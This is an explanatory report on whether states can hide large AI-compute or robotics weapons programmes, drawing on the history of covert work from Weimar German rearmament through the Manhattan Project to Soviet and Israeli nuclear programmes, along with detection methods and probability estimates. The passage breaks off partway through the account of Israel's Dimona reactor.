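# Can a state hide a large AI or robotics weapons programme? What a century of secret weapons work shows about detection

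## What a secret programme has to hide and how outsiders find it

A covert weapons programme is one whose existence, purpose or scale a state deliberately hides from other states. Governments have run such programmes for at least a century to develop aircraft, nuclear bombs, biological agents and computer code, and rivals have uncovered many of them through photographs, defectors, purchase orders and intercepted messages. This record can help test whether a state could now build military artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or armed robots in large numbers, without other states learning of it in time to respond. A state would struggle to hide the existence of the largest AI data centres, but it could hide a fair amount of computing capacity in smaller sites. It could hide the purpose of the computing even more easily.

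A state can hide that a weapon or programme exists, what it is for, or how large it is. South Africa hid the existence of six finished nuclear bombs until 1993, when its government announced that it had built and dismantled them, though other states had suspected a programme since the 1970s. In 1974 India hid the purpose of its drilling at a desert site. American analysts knew of the drilling but thought it was a search for water or oil, when the shaft was for a nuclear test. Iraq hid the scale of its nuclear programme. On the second day of the 1991 Gulf War, US defence officials said that bombing had crippled a small programme, which later proved far larger and less damaged than they thought. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, finds much the same pattern in Iraq, South Africa and India. US officials knew that each state wanted nuclear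 weapons and might be able to build them, but did not know what it intended or how far the work had got.

### What AI and robotics programmes consist of

Large-scale AI development takes specialised chips, data centres, a great deal of electricity, skilled staff and time. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, often lasts weeks or months, and running the finished model takes additional chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for "large-scale" at thousands of chips running for several months. Because chips differ in power, analysts count in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI, in its *Huawei Horinger* entry, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e, has 170 megawatts of power for its computing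 equipment and cost $6.4 billion. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Building OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, took a few thousand workers, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that a project of this kind is substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

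A state that wants drones or robot vehicles by the hundred thousand needs factories, a steady supply of motors, batteries, sensors, radios and small computers, and somewhere to test the machines. Most of the parts are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and an assembly hall looks like any other light-industrial building from above. Testing is harder to hide because the machines must eventually fly or drive outdoors, on ranges that satellites pass over, and they often use radio links that others can pick up. The software that makes one drone more autonomous than another can't be seen from outside the factory.

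### The channels of detection

Outsiders look for signatures, the observable traces of an activity, such as heat, buildings, purchases, emissions or missing scientists. Satellites and other remote sensors are the best-known way to collect them. Arms-control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for a state's own remote collection, which it carries out without the other side's permission.

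Remote sensing works well on things that are big, hot or oddly shaped. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 assessment by the main US scientific advisory body, compares two ways of making the material for roughly ten bombs a year. A plutonium reactor would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites could detect. A centrifuge plant enriching uranium would need about 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of electricity, which is normal for a large commercial building. Finished weapons are even harder to find, because a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres.

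A big AI data centre resembles the reactor in this respect. Epoch AI identifies such sites by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Analysts can sometimes tell a running building from an idle one. At Horinger, in August 2026, coloured streaks in Epoch AI's satellite image showed that cooling fans were turning. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the chips are hidden indoors. Epoch AI often cannot establish who is using them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. The cooling equipment at a site a tenth that size could belong to a hospital or a supermarket.

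Intercepted communications can supply names, orders, delivery dates and sometimes the purpose of a building, which photographs lack. But eavesdroppers must be able to both access the communications and read them. According to Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, the US National Security Agency had no relevant intercepts before India's 1998 nuclear tests because India's nuclear establishment was sending encrypted digital messages by satellite. Small, quiet sites also generate little traffic to intercept.

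The best evidence of a programme's purpose usually comes from a spy, defector or whistleblower who reports from inside it. The National Academies call such people the surest way to find a hidden weapons store. They also estimate that making bombs in secret from scratch would take at least several hundred people, any one of whom could expose the work. The South African weapons programme weakens this argument. By the Academies' own figures it employed about 1,000 people over its life, yet the public learned of the finished bombs only when the president chose to announce them. Sources can also be wrong, or lie. "Curve Ball", an agent of German intelligence, claimed to have conclusive evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes, and the US Secretary of State used his claims in a presentation to the UN Security Council while doubts about him were still unresolved.

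AI projects currently involve many people who could become informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintain the data centres. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that inspectors interview cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as researchers. But a state can pick a small, well-vetted team and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues also expect that automating AI research could reduce the number of people who might talk.

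Procurement and trade records are a good way to find a programme that depends on a few foreign suppliers. A CIA operation against the nuclear black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan helped authorities seize centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. AI chips come from an even narrower supply chain, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that covert AI projects might leave a substantial money trail. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs and production data to estimate which countries hold the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to the company that owned them.

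Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips, though. Epoch AI finds that most leading developers do not own the chips they train on. Smuggled chips disappear from official records, so analysts have to work from allegations. Epoch AI makes two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from evidence of resale inside China, reasoning that every smuggled chip must pass through both stages. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures for China's total AI computing as lower bounds.

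Scientific publications reveal who works on what, so a group of specialists who all stop publishing may also be a sign of a secret programme. In the 1940s, US analysts pieced together the Soviet bomb project from many unrelated sources, including open literature. Monitoring publications works best in fields that normally publish everything. AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so silence from an AI laboratory is weak evidence of military work. The movements of experts may be better evidence. Scher and Thiergart put the number of people able to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication at hundreds to thousands, which is few enough to track.

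Inspectors can get closer than anyone else if they know where to go and the host state lets them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations, measurements and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. By wiping filter paper along a wall, its inspectors can collect particles that show whether anyone has enriched uranium in the building, and to what level. An AI chip keeps no comparable trace of past computations unless someone has built in a way to log them. The main gap in safeguards is undeclared facilities, which a state had a duty to report but did not. Continuous air sampling can help find some of these, because it can detect krypton gas from a small plutonium-separation plant more than 100 kilometres downwind. But a centrifuge plant that makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year might release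 a gram or less of that uranium over the year, and the National Academies found no affordable way to search large areas for such small releases.

Even at declared sites, measured stocks never match the records exactly, so a careful state can hide some material within the margin of error. Suppose a state holds 100 tonnes of bomb material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tonnes either way. The National Academies calculate that if the state leaves 0.4 tonnes out of its declaration, the omission has a 94% chance of going statistically undetected. That chance falls steeply for larger omissions. Accounting therefore limits how much a state can hide, but the limit rises with the size of the programme. In 2005, the limit for Russia or the United States was enough material for several hundred weapons.

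### Noticing, understanding and knowing in time

Outsiders can detect an activity without interpreting it correctly. For example, a satellite may photograph a drilling rig, but analysts may not recognise that the hole is for a bomb. Detection is timely only if it comes early enough for other states to act before the weapon or capability is ready. This depends on how the detection lag compares with the time the programme needs to finish. The detection lag is the time from the start of a programme until a rival is confident that it exists.

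US intelligence recognised India's preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran in 1995, but gave no warning of the tests there in 1974 and 1998. In 1974 American analysts misread the drilling, and the test surprised them. In 1995 they followed the preparation of test shafts for months and understood what they were for. The US ambassador warned the Indian government of sanctions, President Clinton telephoned the prime minister, and India did not test. By 1998 the Indians had learned to bury their cables, work at night and return every vehicle to its usual place before morning. They set off three devices on 11 May. Satellite images from early May reportedly showed unusual activity, but by Hansen's account analysts were slow to study them. If that account is right, analysts could have given warning had they studied the images a few days sooner.

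Outsiders can also mistakenly conclude that a programme exists. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence read scattered and partly false evidence as a sign of active weapons programmes. More sensitive detection brings more false alarms unless interpretation improves too. AI makes interpretation unusually hard, because the same chips in the same building can serve a chatbot in the morning and a weapons laboratory in the afternoon. Outsiders have located Horinger, estimated its capacity and seen its fans turning, but they can't tell from this what Huawei's chips there are computing.

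### How small chances add up

Few programmes have to survive only one search. If outsiders have a chance p of discovering a programme in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, then the chance that they miss it for t years running is (1 − p)^t. The chance that they have found it by then is

1 − (1 − p)^t

A programme with a 10% chance of being discovered each year has a 41% chance of being discovered within five years and a 65% chance within ten. If the yearly chance is 20%, these figures rise to 67% and 89%. Separate detection channels add up in the same way, so three independent channels that each have a 10% chance of exposing the programme in a given year have a combined chance of 27%.

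A programme that is built quickly is therefore easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Over two years, a 10% yearly chance of detection adds up to only 19%, and a 20% yearly chance to 36%. The yearly chance is surely much higher for a giant site in open country, so these low figures are more relevant to small or disguised sites.

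The chance of detection in one year depends on what happened in earlier years, so assuming that years are independent can make the estimate too high or too low. A programme becomes easier to find as it hires more people and builds more. A first clue also makes further clues more likely, because it brings more satellite passes and more agents. Hansen blames the failure to foresee India's 1974 nuclear test mainly on the low priority that India had for American intelligence collection, together with a lack of inside information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) accordingly lets the chance of detection vary over time in its model. It calibrates the model to an IAEA target of about 90% detection for significant diversions of material and applies the same figure to undeclared enrichment. That figure looks too high for undeclared enrichment, given how little a hidden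 centrifuge plant emits.

The formula can also err in the opposite direction, because a well-hidden programme tends to stay well hidden. Suppose half of all secret programmes are so well hidden that nobody will ever find them, and the other half run a 20% risk of discovery each year. The average risk in the first year is still 10%, but after five years outsiders will have found only 34% of the programmes instead of 41%. Three in four of those still secret will be the kind that nobody will find, so each further year without a discovery is a little less reassuring than the formula implies.

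## Secret rearmament and the Manhattan Project, 1919–1945

The Treaty of Versailles, which came into force in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from having military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. The army began secretly evading these limits almost at once and continued until Hitler openly renounced them in March 1935. For the first seven years it had to hide its work from Allied inspectors stationed in Germany as well as from spies and journalists.

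### How Germany evaded the treaty

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, moved much of the forbidden work abroad. In late 1920 he created an office, "Special Group R" (for *Russland*), to deal with Soviet Russia. The country had plenty of room for secret factories and, as HistoryNet explains, was beyond the inspectors' reach. The Soviet government wanted German technology and training in return. In March 1922 the office signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union.

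The Junkers factory lost a great deal of money. From the mid-1920s, the German and Soviet armies also ran joint bases, the most important of which was an air school at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reports that about 120 fighter pilots had trained there by 1933 and nearly 100 observers by 1930. In *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks, the historian Ian Johnson counts nearly 1,000 Germans because he includes the mechanics and engineers who lived at the base. All seven German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes to Lipetsk for testing. At the Kama tank school in Kazan, 800 kilometres east of Moscow, engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested the designs that led to the Panzer I to IV, which made up most of Germany's wartime tank production.

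The navy maintained its knowledge of submarines through a Dutch front company, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw ("engineering office for shipbuilding"). Krupp set it up in 1922 and staffed it with its own naval designers from Kiel, and the German navy subsidised it. Shipyards in Finland built 250-ton boats from drawings made in the Netherlands, and these became the prototypes for the later German submarines U-1 to U-24. A 750-ton boat built at Cádiz in Spain was the model for U-25 and U-26. Burns and Urquidi suspect that this was a legal way round the treaty, since private firms built the boats outside Germany. It also left inspectors with no submarine to find, because Germany did not build one at home until 1935.

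Inside Germany, the army mainly hid old weapons and extra men. In February 1927 its commander, General Wilhelm Heye, told the cabinet that the army controlled about 350,000 illegal rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces, and that there was enough ammunition for one day of battle.

### What the inspectors could see

The main inspection body, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. They could visit, count and supervise destruction, but they could not punish violations and had to ask the Allied governments to put pressure on Germany. German liaison officers sometimes failed to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a barracks or factory an excuse to keep the inspectors out.

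Dual-use goods gave the inspectors trouble from the start. Factories used the same nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and gunpowder, and nearly the same machinery for sporting and military rifles. One British general wondered whether a field kitchen counted as war material. Even so, the inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories by 1924, and found about twice as many relevant plants as the German authorities had reported. Naval inspectors found an early clue to the submarine work in 1920, when they discovered a German firm making conning towers, supposedly for a Dutch customer. The Germans refused to show them the drawings.

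Inspection stopped almost completely in January 1923, after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr industrial region because Germany had defaulted on reparations. Germany would not work with French or Belgian inspectors, and the British would not inspect without them. The Commission carried out a general inspection in the autumn of 1924, making almost 800 visits in six weeks. It found that the army had rebuilt its banned General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits. The Allies sent Germany a list of 13 violations in June 1925, with several dozen specific charges.

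The Commission left on 31 January 1927 with some of these matters unresolved. Its final report stated that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". The Allies kept the report secret until November 1933, when, according to the newspaper report *Germany's Obligations*, a Belgian senator had parts of it published.

### What else the Allies knew

A business quarrel exposed the Russian bases. After his losses in Russia, the owner of Junkers leaked details to members of the German parliament, and on 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that Soviet munitions were being shipped to Germany. Later that month the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann told parliament about the army's dealings with Russia, and the government fell. The detection lag, measured from the Junkers contract to the *Guardian* report, was a little under five years. It may have been shorter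 for careful readers, since The Spectator (1926) remarked that British newspapers had been publishing such facts for months. In 1928 a German newspaper printed the key to the code used in the Junkers deal, in which "cases" meant aeroplanes, according to *Germany and the Soviet*.

Exposure did not end the programme. Lipetsk expanded greatly in 1927, the year after the scandal, and both schools stayed open until 1933.

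After the inspectors left, the Allies relied on military attachés, agents and published material. *The Biggest Failure Ever* (2023), The Battleground's review of a book on the period, notes that much of what British, French and Polish intelligence learned came from generally available sources. French officers found a German firm advertising military aircraft in a trade catalogue. The British found a section called "Generalstab" (General Staff) in the German defence ministry's telephone directory, though the army list omitted it. In 1931 the British attaché in Berlin saw an anti-tank gun with a wooden barrel on a real steel carriage. He thought that if the army had secretly made and stored real barrels, it could equip every unit within hours.

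These methods produced good estimates of manpower. In October 1933 the French general staff put the German army at about 140,000 men, and historians' later figures for that autumn range from 110,000 to 160,000. Estimates of aircraft may have been worse. The British figure for 1932 was 221 aircraft, while the historian Francis Carsten counted 70 for 1931.

Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that no significant evasion escaped the inspectors, though they concede that people who break treaties may not write everything down. Johnson is much less impressed with the inspectors and argues that Western leaders vastly underestimated German military technology in the late 1930s. Both could be right, because the German army had little hidden strength to find in 1931, when it had about ten working tanks, but it had gained trained pilots and tested designs, which were harder to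 count than rifles.

### Why the Allies did not enforce the treaty

The Allies disagreed from the beginning about what the violations meant. In June 1920 the French marshal Ferdinand Foch drafted a protocol accusing Germany of "bad faith". The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had this changed to "lack of goodwill" because he thought the German government was trying to comply in very difficult conditions. His view implied giving Germany more time, while Foch's implied sanctions. The main sanction available was to occupy more German territory, and when France did this in the Ruhr, it lost the use of its inspectors for nearly two years.

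In January 1930 the British chief of staff also judged that the German army was no threat to peace, even though he had listed eight kinds of treaty violation, including illegal recruiting and weapons work in four foreign countries. By then many people in Britain thought the treaty unfair, and British and American firms wanted to do business in Germany and the Soviet Union.

Hitler came to power in January 1933, and that August the French sent London a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. The War Office agreed with about 90% of the evidence, but the Foreign Office took months to answer because it feared wrecking the disarmament conference in Geneva. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, also argued that Britain's information came from secret sources and could not be used as public proof. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the case to the League of Nations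 would bring "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the case.

Simon's point about proof was reasonable. A government can show other governments an inspector's findings, but it often can't show them a spy's report without endangering the spy. By 1933, Germany had been without inspectors for six years.

Hitler waited to announce Germany's rearmament because the Saar, a coal region under League control, was due to vote on its future in January 1935, and he did not want to give France a pretext to occupy it. Germany regained the region on 1 March. Within three weeks he had announced an air force, conscription and an army of 36 divisions, and from then on he tried to make German forces look stronger than they were. *Long Term Deception*, a study of German air rearmament in the CIA's journal, warns that an analyst in 1938 needed to look at evidence from before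 Hitler took power to judge what he was seeing. French estimates of German strength were already too high, because they often counted Nazi paramilitaries as trained soldiers. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France did not realise how much stronger its own army was.

The Allies learned of serious violations early, at least a decade before open rearmament, but they had no agreed response.

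### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, was a much larger secret. The US Army set up its Manhattan District in August 1942, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima three years later. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers, researchers, administrators and soldiers. President Truman's statement on the day of the bombing gave a similar figure, 125,000, and put the cost at $2 billion.

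Most of the money went on factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. One enrichment building at Oak Ridge was U-shaped, with arms about half a mile long, and had its own 238-megawatt power station. Oak Ridge used a few hundred megawatts in all, or between 1% and 2% of the national total. US utilities generated about 26,000 megawatts on average in 1944, so the common claim that the site used a seventh of all American electricity, which would have been about 3,700 megawatts, can't be right.

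General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their own job. This worked well in the factories. Truman said in his statement that few of the workers knew what they were making, since they saw large quantities of material going in and nothing coming out. Los Alamos was harder to divide up, because physicists working on a shared problem had to talk to one another. The army instead fenced the whole town, monitored its communications and gave residents cover stories.

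Press censorship was voluntary but widely observed. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of elements. The list included less relevant elements alongside uranium, because a request about uranium alone would have revealed the secret. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* nevertheless described a secret city in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head. The same month *Astounding Science Fiction* ran a story about a uranium-235 bomb, based on published physics. Security officers investigated, but neither item led to wider coverage.

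### Who found out

The Soviet Union learned of the Allied work before the Manhattan District existed. In the autumn of 1941, its agents in London passed on a secret British finding that an atomic bomb was feasible. By the end of the war, the Soviet Union had several sources inside the American project, and they supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material in all.

The two most important Soviet sources were physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, was already spying when he was sent to America. Ted Hall was 19 when he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Both men passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and having it from two spies reassured the Soviets that it was not American disinformation. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, and Alan Nunn May provided 162 micrograms of enriched uranium.

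American counter-intelligence was split between several agencies, and the project needed scarce talent too badly to be selective in hiring. Groves and his colleagues also cared more about keeping Congress out than about stopping spies. British and American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, by decrypting wartime Soviet cables. A government can therefore believe for years that it has kept a secret its main rival already knows.

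The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked out from scientific journals that there was a secret project. In 1940 he had helped to discover spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei without any outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in Voronezh to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing else on fission, and the leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

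Flerov was right about the cause. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had urged colleagues since 1939 to hold back their results, and in 1940 American scientists arranged for journals to delay sensitive papers. This kept useful data from Germany, but the gap in publication was itself evidence of secret work. Flerov could not tell from it where the work was, how large it was or how far it had got, and it took a specialist to notice the gap at all. Soviet intelligence already had stronger evidence from London, so his letter confirmed a suspicion in Moscow but probably did not create it.

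### Why Germany and Japan did not

German physicists could have drawn the same inference from the same journals, but their own difficulties seem to have misled them. In 1942 the German army decided a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale. Many of the scientists believed they were ahead of the Americans. Ten of them were prisoners in an English country house when they heard about Hiroshima, and hidden microphones recorded Werner Heisenberg, the best known of the group, doubting that the bomb had anything to do with uranium.

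Japanese physicists made a similar mistake. A navy committee concluded in 1943 that an atomic bomb was possible in principle but that even the United States was unlikely to build one during the war. Both countries therefore had little reason to look for a bomb they thought was years away. Neither is known to have had an agent inside the project, and neither could fly reconnaissance aircraft over Tennessee or Washington State.

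### Whether the project is a good precedent

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that more than 100,000 people can work on something without its purpose becoming public, and people often cite it as proof that a government can hide an enormous programme. But most of the workers did not know the purpose, so far fewer people could have given it away. Even a small informed group carries a real risk. If 1,000 people know what a project is for, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of going to a rival, the chance that at least one does so is 63%.

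The Manhattan Project also had advantages that a peacetime programme would lack. Editors and members of Congress accepted censorship because the country was at war. Truman, then a senator, began asking about the Hanford plant in 1943 but stopped at the secretary of war's request. The project lasted only three years. There were also no satellites, which would almost certainly have detected the sites. Each of Hanford's three wartime reactors was designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat, the same output as the reactor that the National Academies judged visible to infrared sensors in orbit.

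Soviet espionage is the most serious objection to treating the Manhattan Project as a well-kept secret. The project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan, but both had poor intelligence in America and wrongly believed the bomb was out of reach. The Soviet Union made a sustained effort to spy on the project and found out about it early and in detail. A state planning a secret programme of this size today, in AI or anything else, should expect its rivals to be more like the Soviet Union than like wartime Japan.

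### The Smyth Report

The US government itself disclosed much of what was still secret. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released an official account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described the scale of the effort and the main methods of separating uranium isotopes and producing plutonium. It left out much of the engineering and how the plutonium bomb worked.

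Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such an important weapon, and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway. Groves also expected tens of thousands of former employees to start talking soon, and wanted a single approved text to show them what they could disclose.

Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of people drafted into their own bomb programme. Groves had defended its release by arguing that it withheld the most advanced technical secrets. His critics replied that knowing the general outline of a successful programme would save a rival time, and the historian Michael Gordin judges them more right than wrong. Groves did not know that Fuchs and Hall had already given the Soviets many of the details the report left out.

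## Nuclear programmes found late, 1945–1990

After Hiroshima, the United States spent decades looking for other countries' bombs, with more money and better equipment than anyone else. It still understood the Soviet, Israeli and South African programmes late. American officials expected a Soviet bomb but misjudged how soon it would come. They recognised Israel's reactor about two years after construction began. They photographed South Africa's test site before the country had a weapon to test, but then could not establish whether it later built one.

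### Soviet Union: the calcium from Bitterfeld

In 1945, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, with help from his spies in the Manhattan Project. American analysts first hoped to follow the work through published papers. This failed because Soviet security was so tight that by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting no useful scientific information (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

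The best early evidence came from a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 the engineer told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Calcium strips the fluorine or oxygen out of uranium compounds and leaves uranium metal, which can fuel a reactor that makes plutonium. By mid-January 1947 the Americans had confirmed the story and learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to make it very pure.

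In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts on the case, describes how he and his colleagues checked that the calcium had no innocent use. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes. American firms made three to five tons a year for non-nuclear purposes. The Soviet order also required calcium with less than one part per million of boron, a purity that nobody making radio tubes needed. Boron absorbs neutrons and can stop a chain reaction.

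The analysts also traced the calcium to Elektrostal, a town 40 miles east of Moscow. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the wartime German project and now worked for the Soviets, was writing home from a Moscow post-office box, but one of his letters in October 1946 was postmarked Elektrostal. A German physicist who had been there for a job interview fled to the West and reported that Riehl was producing uranium on a large scale. Then a source with access to Bitterfeld's records supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium that left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Lowenhaupt thinks that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the Bitterfeld operation as the Russians did.

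American and British officials tried to use this knowledge to slow the Soviet programme. The Americans stopped shipments of vacuum pumps and special steel to the Soviet zone, though Lowenhaupt doubts that this made much difference. In 1948 British and American intelligence officers planned to have an agent at Bitterfeld slip a neutron-absorbing form of boron into the calcium. But the plant then stopped distilling for a year, the agent became afraid of being caught, and the Soviets tested their bomb before anyone carried out the plan.

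### Why the estimates were wrong

In October 1946 the CIA's forerunner estimated that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis made the estimate less accurate by moving it later. By July 1948 the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the "most probable" was mid-1953. Analysts repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

The analysts relied too heavily on an estimate of how much uranium ore the Soviets had. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that there was little inside it. But a ton of distilled calcium could produce roughly two tons of uranium metal, so 30 tons of calcium a month implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month, enough to supply two reactors as large as those at Hanford. The analysts reached this conclusion in June 1947,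 then rejected it because their ore estimate was too low to support a project of that size. The two figures still conflicted in mid-1949, when the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons and at most 1,320.

The Soviets were in fact mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris" for the mistake. Steury suggests that scientifically trained analysts trusted geological data more than a spy's report. Steury adds that the office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb.

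The earliest possible date was wrong for a simpler reason, which was that the analysts dated the first Soviet reactor about six months too late. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage of a small experimental reactor and would need another 31 months to reach a first test, as the Americans had. This gave January 1950. But the first Soviet reactor had started up on Christmas Day 1946, and 31 months from then is late July 1949, about a month before the actual test. The analysts had seen a sign of the reactor, because in February 1947 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld more realistic limits on impurities, based on what they had learned from running it. At the time the analysts attributed the change to a more preliminary experiment.

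### How debris revealed the test

The United States could detect the test because a few officials had prepared for one earlier than seemed necessary from the estimates. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether anyone was watching for a foreign nuclear explosion and learned that nobody was. That September General Eisenhower gave the job to the air force. By the spring of 1949 weather planes were routinely carrying filter papers through air drifting east from the Soviet Union.

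On 3 September 1949 one of these planes flew from Japan to Alaska. A filter exposed for three hours on the flight gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, according to Northrup and Rock in the CIA's journal. The air force had lowered its alarm threshold from 100 counts to 50 a month earlier. This was the system's 112th alert, and all 111 before it had natural causes, such as earthquakes. A second filter from the same flight gave 153 counts. Over the next two weeks the air force made 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

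An explosion leaves a mixture of radioactive isotopes, known as fission products, when it splits uranium or plutonium nuclei. Each isotope decays at its own rate, so the proportions change in a predictable way. Cerium-141 has a half-life of about 32.5 days and cerium-144 one of about 285 days. If R₀ is the ratio of the first to the second just after the explosion and R is the ratio in the sample, the age of the debris is

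t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two decay rates, each equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life. With these two isotopes the ratio halves about every 37 days. A sample in which it has fallen to three-quarters of its starting value is therefore about 15 days old. American scientists knew what starting ratios to expect from their own tests. In a bomb nearly all the fission happens at once, so different pairs of isotopes should give the same date, whereas a reactor makes its fission products over weeks or months and gives a mixture of ages.

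Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford describe in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* how their navy laboratory collected debris in rainwater from clean aluminium roofs in Alaska and Washington. They added aluminium sulphate, which city waterworks use to make dirt settle, and this concentrated the radioactive particles enough to analyse. They had practised on old rainwater from cisterns in the Virgin Islands, and the isotope ratios in it matched an American test in the Pacific. From their samples in September 1949, they worked out that the fission had probably taken place no earlier than 24 August. Air force scientists, using their filters and weather records, narrowed the date to the last few days of the month, and the test had in fact taken place on 29 August.

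Debris can also show what a bomb contained. The samples included neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, so the device contained ordinary uranium as well as its explosive core. The navy's chemists separated a trace of another heavy element that gave off about ten alpha particles a minute. They measured the tracks these particles left in photographic emulsion, and the lengths matched those from plutonium.

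Debris was much less useful for finding the site, because analysts tracing the winds backwards could place the explosion only somewhere in a huge stretch of Asia. They later found weak signals in earlier recordings of low-frequency sound from two stations, and used them to locate the test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and estimate its power at about 20 kilotons.

President Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September. The Soviet leaders had kept quiet about it and, according to Burr (2009), did not know that the Americans had such a detection system. Three days before the announcement, the CIA's estimates office had again estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. By 16 September, with the debris already in the laboratory, a defence research board had ordered a halt to further spending on the detection system, and officials had to persuade the board's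 chairman to reverse the order.

### Israel: the reactor at Dimona

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons. In October 1957 France secretly agreed to supply a large reactor suited to making plutonium, and excavation began the following year near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which the reactor needed, and shipped it from Britain. Israel also openly bought a small research reactor from the United States, partly as camouflage for the large one.

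American officials received several clues and followed up none of them in time. In March 1958 the State Department asked its embassy in Tel Aviv about press reports of French and Israeli nuclear cooperation. The head of Israel's atomic energy commission told a diplomat that the arrangement covered only information, but he also mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor. Intelligence analysts assumed he meant the small American one. In June 1959 a Norwegian official told the US Atomic Energy Commission about the heavy water. The memorandum on this reached only mid-level officials, and senior officials first saw it in December 1960.

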